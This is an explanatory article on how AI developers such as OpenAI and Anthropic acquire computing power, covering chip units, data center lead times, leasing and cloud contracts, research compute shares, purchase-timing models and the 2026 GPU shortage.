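# When AI Developers Buy Computing Power, and How It Affects Their Research

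## How AI developers get computing power and what they use it for

Making an AI model takes a very large amount of calculation. To train a model, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind starts with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer runs the network over text, images and practice problems while an algorithm adjusts those numbers to improve its answers. Afterwards, the developer runs the finished model to answer users' questions or write their code, which the industry calls inference. Both training and inference take place on specialized chips in large data centers. "Compute" is the usual word for both the capacity of those chips and an amount of calculation done on them.

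Compute is expensive (it is Anthropic's largest operating expense), and a new data center typically takes one to two years to build. Developers therefore have to decide how much to buy well before they know how many customers they will have or what their researchers will want to try. Some companies signed very large contracts early, and others added capacity in steps. Elon Musk's xAI built one big cluster at once, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies own. It is hard to establish how much these choices changed the pace of research, partly because developers disclose little about their compute and outsiders have to estimate the rest.

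### Chips and units

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. GPUs suit neural networks because they do many simple multiplications at once. Google designs an alternative called the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium. OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost entirely through 2025. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and its rival AMD, using its own software to assign work among them, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

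Because these chips differ a lot in speed, analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One H100e is the H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that neural networks tolerate well, and equals 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak rate of 1,299 trillion, or about two-thirds of an H100e, and Nvidia's later GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. These peak rates come from specification sheets, and real work runs at some fraction of them.

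The other common measure is electrical power. Companies that build data centers plan around it and tend to announce capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Converting gigawatts to H100e requires a few assumptions, and OpenAI is the best example to use because it has published its own power figures. The conversion below comes from *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks chips and data centers.

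OpenAI's figure for its computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 GW. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power available to the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling and other building overheads. It gives a 10% chance that the figure includes those overheads, in which case the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. An H100, with its share of the surrounding server and network, draws about 1,450 watts, and a GB200 about 2,090, so 1.9 GW would power roughly 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. OpenAI had a mixture, which Epoch AI assumes followed Nvidia's sales from year to year. This gives about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million, which supports the first estimate,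 though both ranges are wide.

A gigawatt in late 2025 therefore corresponded to roughly 900,000 H100e if the chips were mostly Nvidia's, about 750,000 with Trainium2, and about a million with Google's TPUs. The number of H100e per gigawatt rises as newer chips replace older ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

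### From an empty site to a running chip

A data center first needs land with electricity. A site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment already secured is worth far more than an empty field of the same size, and relatively few companies hold such sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack, a data center operator, dealt with this by taking capacity at five sites from several site developers in parallel, rather than waiting for one company to prepare everything.

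Construction is usually the longest stage. Epoch AI tracks the largest American projects through satellite images and building permits. As of January 2026, the sites it tracked took from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus for OpenAI, is a fairly typical large project. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it takes around two years to build and costs $32 billion, including computing equipment. Colossus, xAI's first big cluster, was an exception, ready in 122 days.

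After a data center's roof is finished, crews still have to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network. Satellite images don't show this work, so Epoch AI assumes by default that the data center starts operating 150 days after the roof is completed. If the images show no cooling or power equipment by then, Epoch AI moves its estimated opening date later.

An order for tens of thousands of AI chips takes very roughly half a year to fill. Meta had a six-month lead time when it added 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s to a research cluster. The chipmaker records a sale when it delivers the hardware, but the buyer may be a server manufacturer, and the chips may then spend months in assembly, transit or storage. Epoch AI estimates that chips begin operating half a quarter to two quarters after they are sold, with about one quarter as the middle estimate, but says detailed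 evidence is lacking. In one of the few disclosures, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, reported about three months from delivery to paid use, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Technical problems can also delay many buyers at once, as in early 2025, when many GB200 systems reportedly stood unused for months because the racks overheated.

This lag matters when a fleet is growing quickly, because a large share of its chips are always new. Epoch AI estimates that only about 70% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were operational.

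Contracted computing capacity tends to arrive in stages. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave became public in late September 2025. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was still paying at most about a third of the eventual annual rate in the first quarter of 2026.

How long all this takes depends mostly on how much a developer wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough figures, from a time when the largest AI cluster drew about 300 megawatts:

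| What the developer needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips in an existing cloud | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center with a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
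| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, so Epoch AI expected growth to slow. The leading developers have shown little sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, and in *Our latest work* (November 2026) it estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. The lead times could still be about right, because a company can grow quickly despite them if it signs contracts early enough or rents capacity that another company has already built.

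### Owning, leasing and renting

A developer that owns its data centers and chips bears nearly all of the risk that construction runs late, customers fail to appear or a better chip comes out. In exchange, it controls the schedule and pays no profit margin to a cloud company. Speed can be another reason to own. xAI tried to arrange capacity with the cloud company Oracle for its model Grok 3, then decided that acquiring the hardware itself would be faster. Google and Meta own enormous amounts of computing hardware, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

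Leasing chips is a newer arrangement, and Anthropic's lease of more than 1 GW of Google TPUs is the best-documented example. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys racks of TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip designer that profits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom has also promised to cover much of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. The investors who lent the other $4.5 billion don't have this protection and are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, while most of the protected lenders charge 5.75%.

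Leasing lets Anthropic get the chips without having to fund the purchase, and others share the loss if Anthropic fails. But as long as it stays solvent, it owes five years of payments, even if it has no use for the chips. Leasing isn't especially quick either. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. The racks also need buildings, which are covered by separate, longer leases (an initial ten years at one of the five sites).

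OpenAI and Anthropic most often get computing power through long cloud contracts. A company such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle or CoreWeave builds and owns the data center, and the developer agrees to pay for capacity for a set period. Five years is typical, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, though Anthropic's agreements range from one year to twenty. The cloud company handles construction and bears the risk of what the hardware will be worth when the contract ends, while the developer bears most of the risk of weak demand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending even if its customers use little, while many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. This mismatch is the main reason early commitment is risky. Delivery takes weeks if the capacity already exists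 and years if the cloud company still has to build it.

Some long contracts are easier to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in the Colossus data centers from SpaceX, which had by then acquired xAI. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The capacity began to arrive that same month because the data centers were already built and had chips installed. The deal gives Anthropic fast delivery and an easy exit, but SpaceX can leave just as easily, and it trains models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic warns of a related risk in its own prospectus, which is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own AI products first when compute is short.

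Developers that need small amounts of computing power can rent it for short periods. Amazon's cloud lets a customer reserve 512 GPUs, initially for up to two weeks, and Google's takes reservations for as many as 1,024 TPUs between six hours and three days ahead. The provider bears the risk that the chips stand idle. A thousand H100s for two months is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ operations, the same order of magnitude as the run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. That is plenty for an academic group or a small company. Short rentals can't be the main source for a developer that needs the equivalent of a million H100s, because no one can supply that much at three days' notice.

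### Where research compute goes

Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between customers and research. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split for 2024 from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning OpenAI was spreading a larger bill across more than one year's accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted the full bill as $2 billion. That makes about $5 billion for research compute in the broad sense, which covers all model development, and about $2 billion for inference. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts.

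The balance has since shifted. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute spending, about $8 billion, went to research. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to final training runs, the ones that produced the models it released or announced. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final run for models from roughly spring 2024 to spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These assumptions give loose bounds of about $130 million, using all the low values, and $1.2 billion, using all the high ones. Even the upper bound is less than a quarter of the $5 billion total. The two-year assumption makes little difference to the result. If the research bill had been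 $1 billion instead of $2 billion, the share spent on final runs would rise from about 10% to 12%.

That was one company in one year. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, then listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the disclosures to repeat the exercise for Epoch AI. They matched each company's spending to the models it released in a window one quarter later, since the money goes out some months before a model appears. They then priced each final run with a simple formula:

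cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak rate that a run achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for the main phase of training and less for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practices on tasks and gets scored. The price was again $1.50 to $3. At 25% and $2, for instance, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs some $2.2 million. They drew the uncertain values at random 50,000 times to see how far the answer could move. The middle estimates were:

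| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their listing documents, while OpenAI's is an estimate based on press reports. All three shares are estimates, and MiniMax's is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be somewhat too high, since its disclosed spending excludes hardware it owns. These uncertainties are far too small to make final runs the larger part of the total at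 any of the three companies.

The rest of the money goes to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), tests of ideas before the company commits to a big run, and models it never releases. A company behind the frontier might need less of this, because it can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion.

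These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation are probably different. Developers pay for chips by the hour, whether or not the chips are busy. Engineers tune final runs to keep chips busy, whereas research involves failed jobs, debugging and gaps between experiments. If final runs achieved 30% of the chips' peak performance and everything else achieved 15%, the final runs that took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending would account for about 17.5% of the operations performed, which is still a small minority.

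When a developer announces a purchase of chips "for training", it will use them mostly for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 900,000 H100e of research compute at the end of 2025. If the 2024 proportions still held (nobody outside the company knows whether they did), final runs would use fewer than 90,000 of those on average over a year, and experiments and other development work would use more than 800,000. Final runs still affect what a developer buys, because each one needs all its chips at once. GPT-4.5's final run used tens of thousands of H100s for three to five months. During a final run, researchers have only the remaining chips for their other work.

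## Buying early, buying late, and buying in steps

Experiments use most research compute and run all year, so a developer gains from every extra month its chips are running. But it also gains from waiting, because next year's chips will do more calculation per dollar.

### Waiting for better chips

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for chips and cares about the next three years. Chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the historical rate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If one unit is the capacity the whole budget would buy today, a developer that spends everything on the first day has one unit for three years, or 3.0 capacity-years.

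If it spends evenly instead, a third of the budget goes out each year, and a dollar spent after t years buys 1.3ᵗ times as much as a dollar today. Adding up all the purchases so far gives

capacity after t years = (1.3ᵗ − 1) ÷ (3 × ln 1.3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. After three years this comes to about 1.5 units, so the stepwise buyer ends with half as much capacity again as the early buyer. But it started from nothing. Over the whole three years it gets only about 2.0 capacity-years, and it doesn't overtake the early buyer's capacity until about 2.2 years in. If both then stopped buying and kept their chips running, the stepwise buyer would catch up in total calculation after about five years.

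The size of the steps also matters. If the developer makes three equal purchases, one at the start of each year, it gets 2.4 capacity-years and ends with 1.3 units.

| Plan | Yearly improvement in chips | Capacity-years over three years | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | any | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Three equal yearly purchases | 30% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Even spending | 30% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
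| Even spending | 49% | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The last row is included because chips have lately improved faster than 30% a year. Epoch AI found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Even at that rate, a buyer who spreads spending evenly over three years gets less total computation in that time than one who buys early. Chips would have to improve by about 82% a year for the two to match.

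The improvement was uneven, though. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024, because most spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. A developer with a three-year plan that waited from 2023 to 2024 to buy would have ended up with less total computation (1.23 units for two years, or about 2.5 capacity-years instead of 3). One that waited from 2024 to 2025 would have ended up with more (1.91 units for two years, or about 3.8 capacity-years).

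Buyers can partly foresee these jumps because Nvidia announces its chips years ahead. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that large cloud companies already have Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in production, and that Vera Rubin Ultra will follow in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028. A developer that fills a data center with Vera Rubin chips this winter gives up the chance to fill it with Feynman chips two years later.

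The calculations above leave out electricity, interest and resale. Including them would favor the stepwise buyer, who borrows less, runs more efficient chips and has newer ones to sell at the end. But the calculations also assume that chips are always available and that their price falls as expected, which makes buying in steps look better.

The reasoning is older than the AI industry. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a scientist with a big calculation should put off buying a computer. The paper was half a joke (it took them two days to write), but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that takes N months on today's machine then finishes, after a wait of s months and the purchase of a faster machine, in

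s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting to buy makes a job finish sooner only if the job would otherwise take longer than 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. For a job of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year before buying, which saves 3.25 months.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI training, but fixes the deadline instead of the amount of work. Each month of delay gets the developer slightly faster chips but leaves less time to use them. The two effects balance when the remaining time is 1/g years, where g is the continuous rate of improvement. The paper estimates g at 0.281, or about 32% a year, which gives 3.55 years. A developer with less time than that should buy now, which is why the early purchase comes out ahead in the three-year example. At 49% a year the balance point falls to 2.5 years, so the best time for a single purchase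 in that example would be about six months in. Waiting until then would add less than 2% to the total computation.

Sevilla and colleagues also considered developers whose budgets grow. If a developer can't add chips to a training run after it starts, it should wait for the bigger budget, and the longest sensible run shrinks to about nine months. If it can add chips, a growing budget is no reason to delay the first purchase, and it should spend new money on chips as soon as the money comes in. Much stepwise buying is probably of this kind. A company whose revenue triples in a year is usually spending money as it comes in rather than saving it for better hardware, and could only buy earlier by promising money it hasn't earned.

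Algorithms also improve, and faster than chips do. In a later update of the training-run calculation, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. This is a good reason to start a particular training run later, but a weaker reason to buy chips later, since old chips can run new algorithms. It does make capacity in later years more valuable. If an hour of chip time achieved three times as much each year as the year before, spending evenly in the three-year example would come out about 3% ahead of buying early, instead of a third behind. That probably overstates the case for waiting, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the early buyer can run more of them in the first two years.

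It isn't clear that developers decide this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the calculated limits with the lengths of past runs. The runs fit every limit except the shortest, but the data did not support the underlying account of how developers choose. A defender of the limits, responding to the post, thought that developers mostly weigh the gains from more training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The same applies to buying chips, because a total of capacity-years counts the first and third years equally, while a developer may care much more about having the best model at a particular moment.

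### Committing before the revenue arrives

The fixed budget is the least realistic part of the example, because an independent AI developer commits to spending revenue and investment it has not yet received.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained how this affects research in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In Amodei's model, the developer first decides how much compute to buy. Customers then use as much of it as they need, and research gets the rest. The developer can have a target for the split, but the actual split depends on customer demand.

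His example was a developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers, who pay $150 billion, so each dollar of inference brings in $3. The other half goes to research, and the developer makes $50 billion. Amodei called these stylized numbers and said they weren't Anthropic's. They also leave out every cost except compute. For revenue of R billion dollars, the model gives

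research compute = 100 − R ÷ 3
profit = R − 100

| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | +$110 billion |

If sales are lower than expected, the company loses money and its researchers have more compute than they planned. Higher sales than expected bring a large profit but leave researchers short of compute, because every extra $3 of revenue takes $1 of compute away from research. Amodei therefore thinks a profit in this industry mostly means the developer underestimated demand.

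Developers do run into this shortage. In spring 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up projects because it lacked compute (quoted in Tunguz, 2026, an investor's blog).

In the model, if the developer instead bought $60 billion of compute, it would make a profit of $30 billion even at the lowest revenue in the table. At the highest revenue, though, customers would need $70 billion of inference, so the developer would have to turn some of them away even if it stopped all research. With $200 billion of compute, it would always have at least $130 billion for research, but it would lose $110 billion at the lowest revenue and make only $10 billion at the highest.

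Amodei expects developers to settle on a research share in the middle, because research has diminishing returns. Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling brings roughly the same improvement. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion budget multiplies it by 1.4, which is about half a doubling. If the developer spent that $20 billion on serving customers instead, they would pay it $60 billion. But a developer that spent nothing on research would soon lose its customers to better models.

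### Amodei's bankruptcy argument and Patel's objection

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Because data centers take a year or two to arrange, the company had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it wanted for the end of 2027. If growth continued at the same rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by then, and Anthropic could in theory commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

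Amodei said that such a purchase would bankrupt the company even if revenue reached $800 billion, 20% below the forecast, which would be a small error for a forecast like this. Revenue would reach $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. He said Anthropic had therefore bought enough computing power to serve strong growth, but not another tenfold increase every year, and accepted that it might be unable to meet all the demand.

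A developer that buys too little computing power loses profit and research time, which it may be able to make up later, but one that buys far too much may not survive. Buying too much is most dangerous for a company whose income depends on AI alone. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) contrasted Amodei's position with the capital spending that larger companies planned for 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent) and up to $135 billion at Meta. Those companies have big profits from other businesses, so they can get through a bad year for AI.

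A developer with too much compute could try to rent some of it out, and a few renters were doing this in early 2026. But if AI revenue fell short of expectations across the industry, many developers would have spare capacity at the same time, and it would rent for little.

Patel thought Amodei's caution was hard to reconcile with his forecasts. Amodei expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and has a hunch that it will take only one or two. Patel pointed out that the world pays people about $50 trillion a year in wages, so compute that could run such a system should be worth trillions. The developer also wouldn't have to wait for slow customers such as drug companies and banks, because the AI geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a system.

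Amodei replied that he was much surer of the technology than of the revenue. Even if an AI could in theory cure every disease, the cures would still need trials, factories and regulatory approval, and big companies are slow to adopt even software that is easy to install. He thought the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or at most five, but a one-year delay would be enough to ruin a developer with a trillion-dollar annual bill.

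Amodei also doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more progress than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying the trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. He roughly estimated that the industry was building 10–15 GW in 2026 and growing threefold a year, which would bring it to around 300 GW in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, this comes to several trillion dollars a year, so he saw no conflict with his forecasts. These figures are for the whole industry and don't show how much compute one developer should try to get.

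Whether Patel is right depends a lot on who pays for the compute until sales catch up. If very capable AI mainly speeds up AI research, the developer benefits immediately but still has to pay the cloud company in cash, so investors would have to cover the bills. A purchase on Patel's scale therefore needs very patient investors as well as fast technical progress. Amodei's argument is also incomplete, because it rules out spending $1 trillion a year on the strength of $10 billion in revenue, which almost nobody was proposing. It is much less useful for judging whether a developer that bought $100 billion of compute should have bought $150 billion.

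In the months after the interview, demand came in at the high end. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sought more compute.

### When capacity runs short

A cautious developer expects to be able to buy more later at a reasonable price, which was a fair expectation until late 2025. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

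Prices then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the one-year H100 rental price at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, almost 40% above its October low of $1.70. In May, Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% so far in 2026, and considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Blackwell prices rose faster, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to Tunguz.

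Supply problems made the shortage worse. Memory prices rose sharply over the winter, and server makers then raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them. As a result, some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects just as demand for coding agents and AI-generated video was growing rapidly.

Prices kept rising into the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers were renewing long leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

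The 30% figure is best read as a rough estimate for the first months of 2026, because not every measure rose by that much. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite H100 price, which combines listings with contract surveys, and it barely moved between December 2025 and March 2026 ($2.81 to $2.80). Providers of on-demand GPUs seldom change their posted rates, and when demand rises they run out of GPUs instead, as they had by February. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

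Even a 30% rise in prices is expensive for a developer that had planned to rent later. Suppose it waits a year, expecting its money to buy 30% more computing power, but prices rise by 30% instead. A budget that would have bought 1 unit at the start of the year now buys 0.77 units instead of the expected 1.3, about 40% less than planned.

A developer that waits may also find nothing to rent. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When it asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. A developer that had put off a long commitment in order to stay flexible might therefore have had to sign one anyway, on worse terms.

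A buyer that hesitates can also lose a particular site. According to Semafor's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*, both companies discussed taking capacity at Monarch, a large data center that the cloud company Nscale is building, before Anthropic got it. Microsoft pulled out while reviewing its data center plans, and Google's deal fell through after an internal review of its computing needs and spending. Both still had not reached an agreement when Anthropic was ready to sign, though neither seems to have been outbid.

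An early contract can look bad for years and then look good again. A developer that signed a long H100 contract in 2023 would have spent most of the next two years paying more than new customers. By spring 2026, some H100 customers were renewing at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years before.

### Long leases and small sites

The large developers deal with these risks by holding several kinds of contract at once. Long contracts are often for clusters of at least 50 or 100 megawatts, according to SemiAnalysis, and 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The developer gets a lot of compute in one deal and can influence the cluster's design. In June 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centers totaling over 1 gigawatt, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from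 Google* (2026).

Large sites are slow to open, so in the meantime developers use whatever capacity they can get sooner. They renew leases on old H100s and sign shorter contracts, which leaves less for smaller companies. By September 2026 they were also looking for smaller data centers, of 20 to 30 megawatts. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) describes these as capacity to use while the gigawatt projects are under construction. Li, in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, summarizes a CNBC report that Anthropic was looking in Britain and the Nordic countries, OpenAI was looking in the Nordic countries, and both were in talks in the United States. OpenAI responded that it is building a varied portfolio of compute because different work needs different infrastructure.

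At SemiAnalysis's ratio, a site of this size holds roughly 10,000 to 14,000 GB300s, and a developer would need about 40 such sites to make up a gigawatt. Small sites appeal to developers because they can provide computing power sooner. Jabez Tan of Structure Research, a firm that studies data centers, told CNBC that it is often more practical to take a few megawatts at a site that already has power than to wait for one location to free up a large block. Big projects face local opposition in the United States and shortages of land and electricity in much of Europe. Crusoe, which built a large Texas campus for OpenAI, is investing more in small data centers, partly to limit the damage when large projects run late.

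Small sites suit inference better than training. A large training run needs many chips working together in one cluster, whereas a developer can handle separate customer requests at different sites. Small sites can still help researchers indirectly. In Amodei's model, moving $1 billion of inference from a developer's main clusters to small sites frees $1 billion of compute for research, in clusters big enough for large experiments.

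Developers can also reduce their risk by asking for the right to cancel early. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted this option in a possible two-year lease of Meta's capacity, similar to the one in its SpaceX contract. Suppose $20 billion of the $100 billion commitment in Amodei's example could be canceled this way. If revenue turned out to be only $90 billion, the developer could cancel and make $10 billion instead of losing $10 billion, though its research compute would fall from $70 billion to $50 billion. Suppliers have little reason to offer this option for free when capacity is scarce, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying SpaceX well above the usual price.

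## OpenAI: large commitments ahead of revenue

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer that committed to compute long before it had the revenue to pay for it. During 2025 it announced about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments, and at the end of that year its annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion. However, some of the announced deals were not yet contracts, and some of its largest contracts are for unbuilt data centers. OpenAI's researchers can use only the chips that are already running, which are a small part of the total.

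### From one supplier to many

OpenAI used to get its computing power from Microsoft, which is also one of its biggest investors. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reported that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now worked with many. In August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) named ten suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing power, while Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras supply chips. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and its subsidiary SB Energy develop sites and power plants. OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño.

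Having several suppliers protects OpenAI if one of them delivers late, and Friar wrote that it keeps prices down. It also lets the company train its best models on the most capable chips and serve routine requests on cheaper ones.

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its running capacity over several years. The table shows Friar's figures alongside Epoch AI's estimates of the chips involved.

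| End of year | Running capacity | Estimated chips | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | over $20 billion |

Power grew 9.5-fold over the two years and computing power about 17-fold, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

In all three years OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualized revenue for each gigawatt. Friar takes this as a sign that compute limits revenue, and believes that with more compute OpenAI would have gained customers faster. That may well be right, but three data points can't establish it. A company whose revenue triples can also raise more money and rent more chips, which would produce the same pattern. Friar herself wrote that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes falls behind it.

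OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave this figure in May while testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, as Rooprai reported for Reuters. OpenAI spent about $30 million on compute in 2017.

Brockman didn't convert the $50 billion into gigawatts, but it would pay for an average of roughly 3.3 to 5 GW over the year at the $10–15 billion per gigawatt-year that Amodei uses. OpenAI's 2025 spending falls within that range. It spent about $16 billion while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, or around $13 billion per gigawatt-year.

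### What the $1.4 trillion covered

OpenAI has said it is committed to investing more than $1.4 trillion in AI infrastructure "in the coming years", according to Coinlive. Even spread over eight years, that would be $175 billion a year, or almost nine times its annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

This total is best treated as an announcement, because at least one of the large deals OpenAI announced that year wasn't yet a contract. In November 2025 Nvidia told its investors there was "no assurance" that its agreement with OpenAI would become one, The American Bazaar reported.

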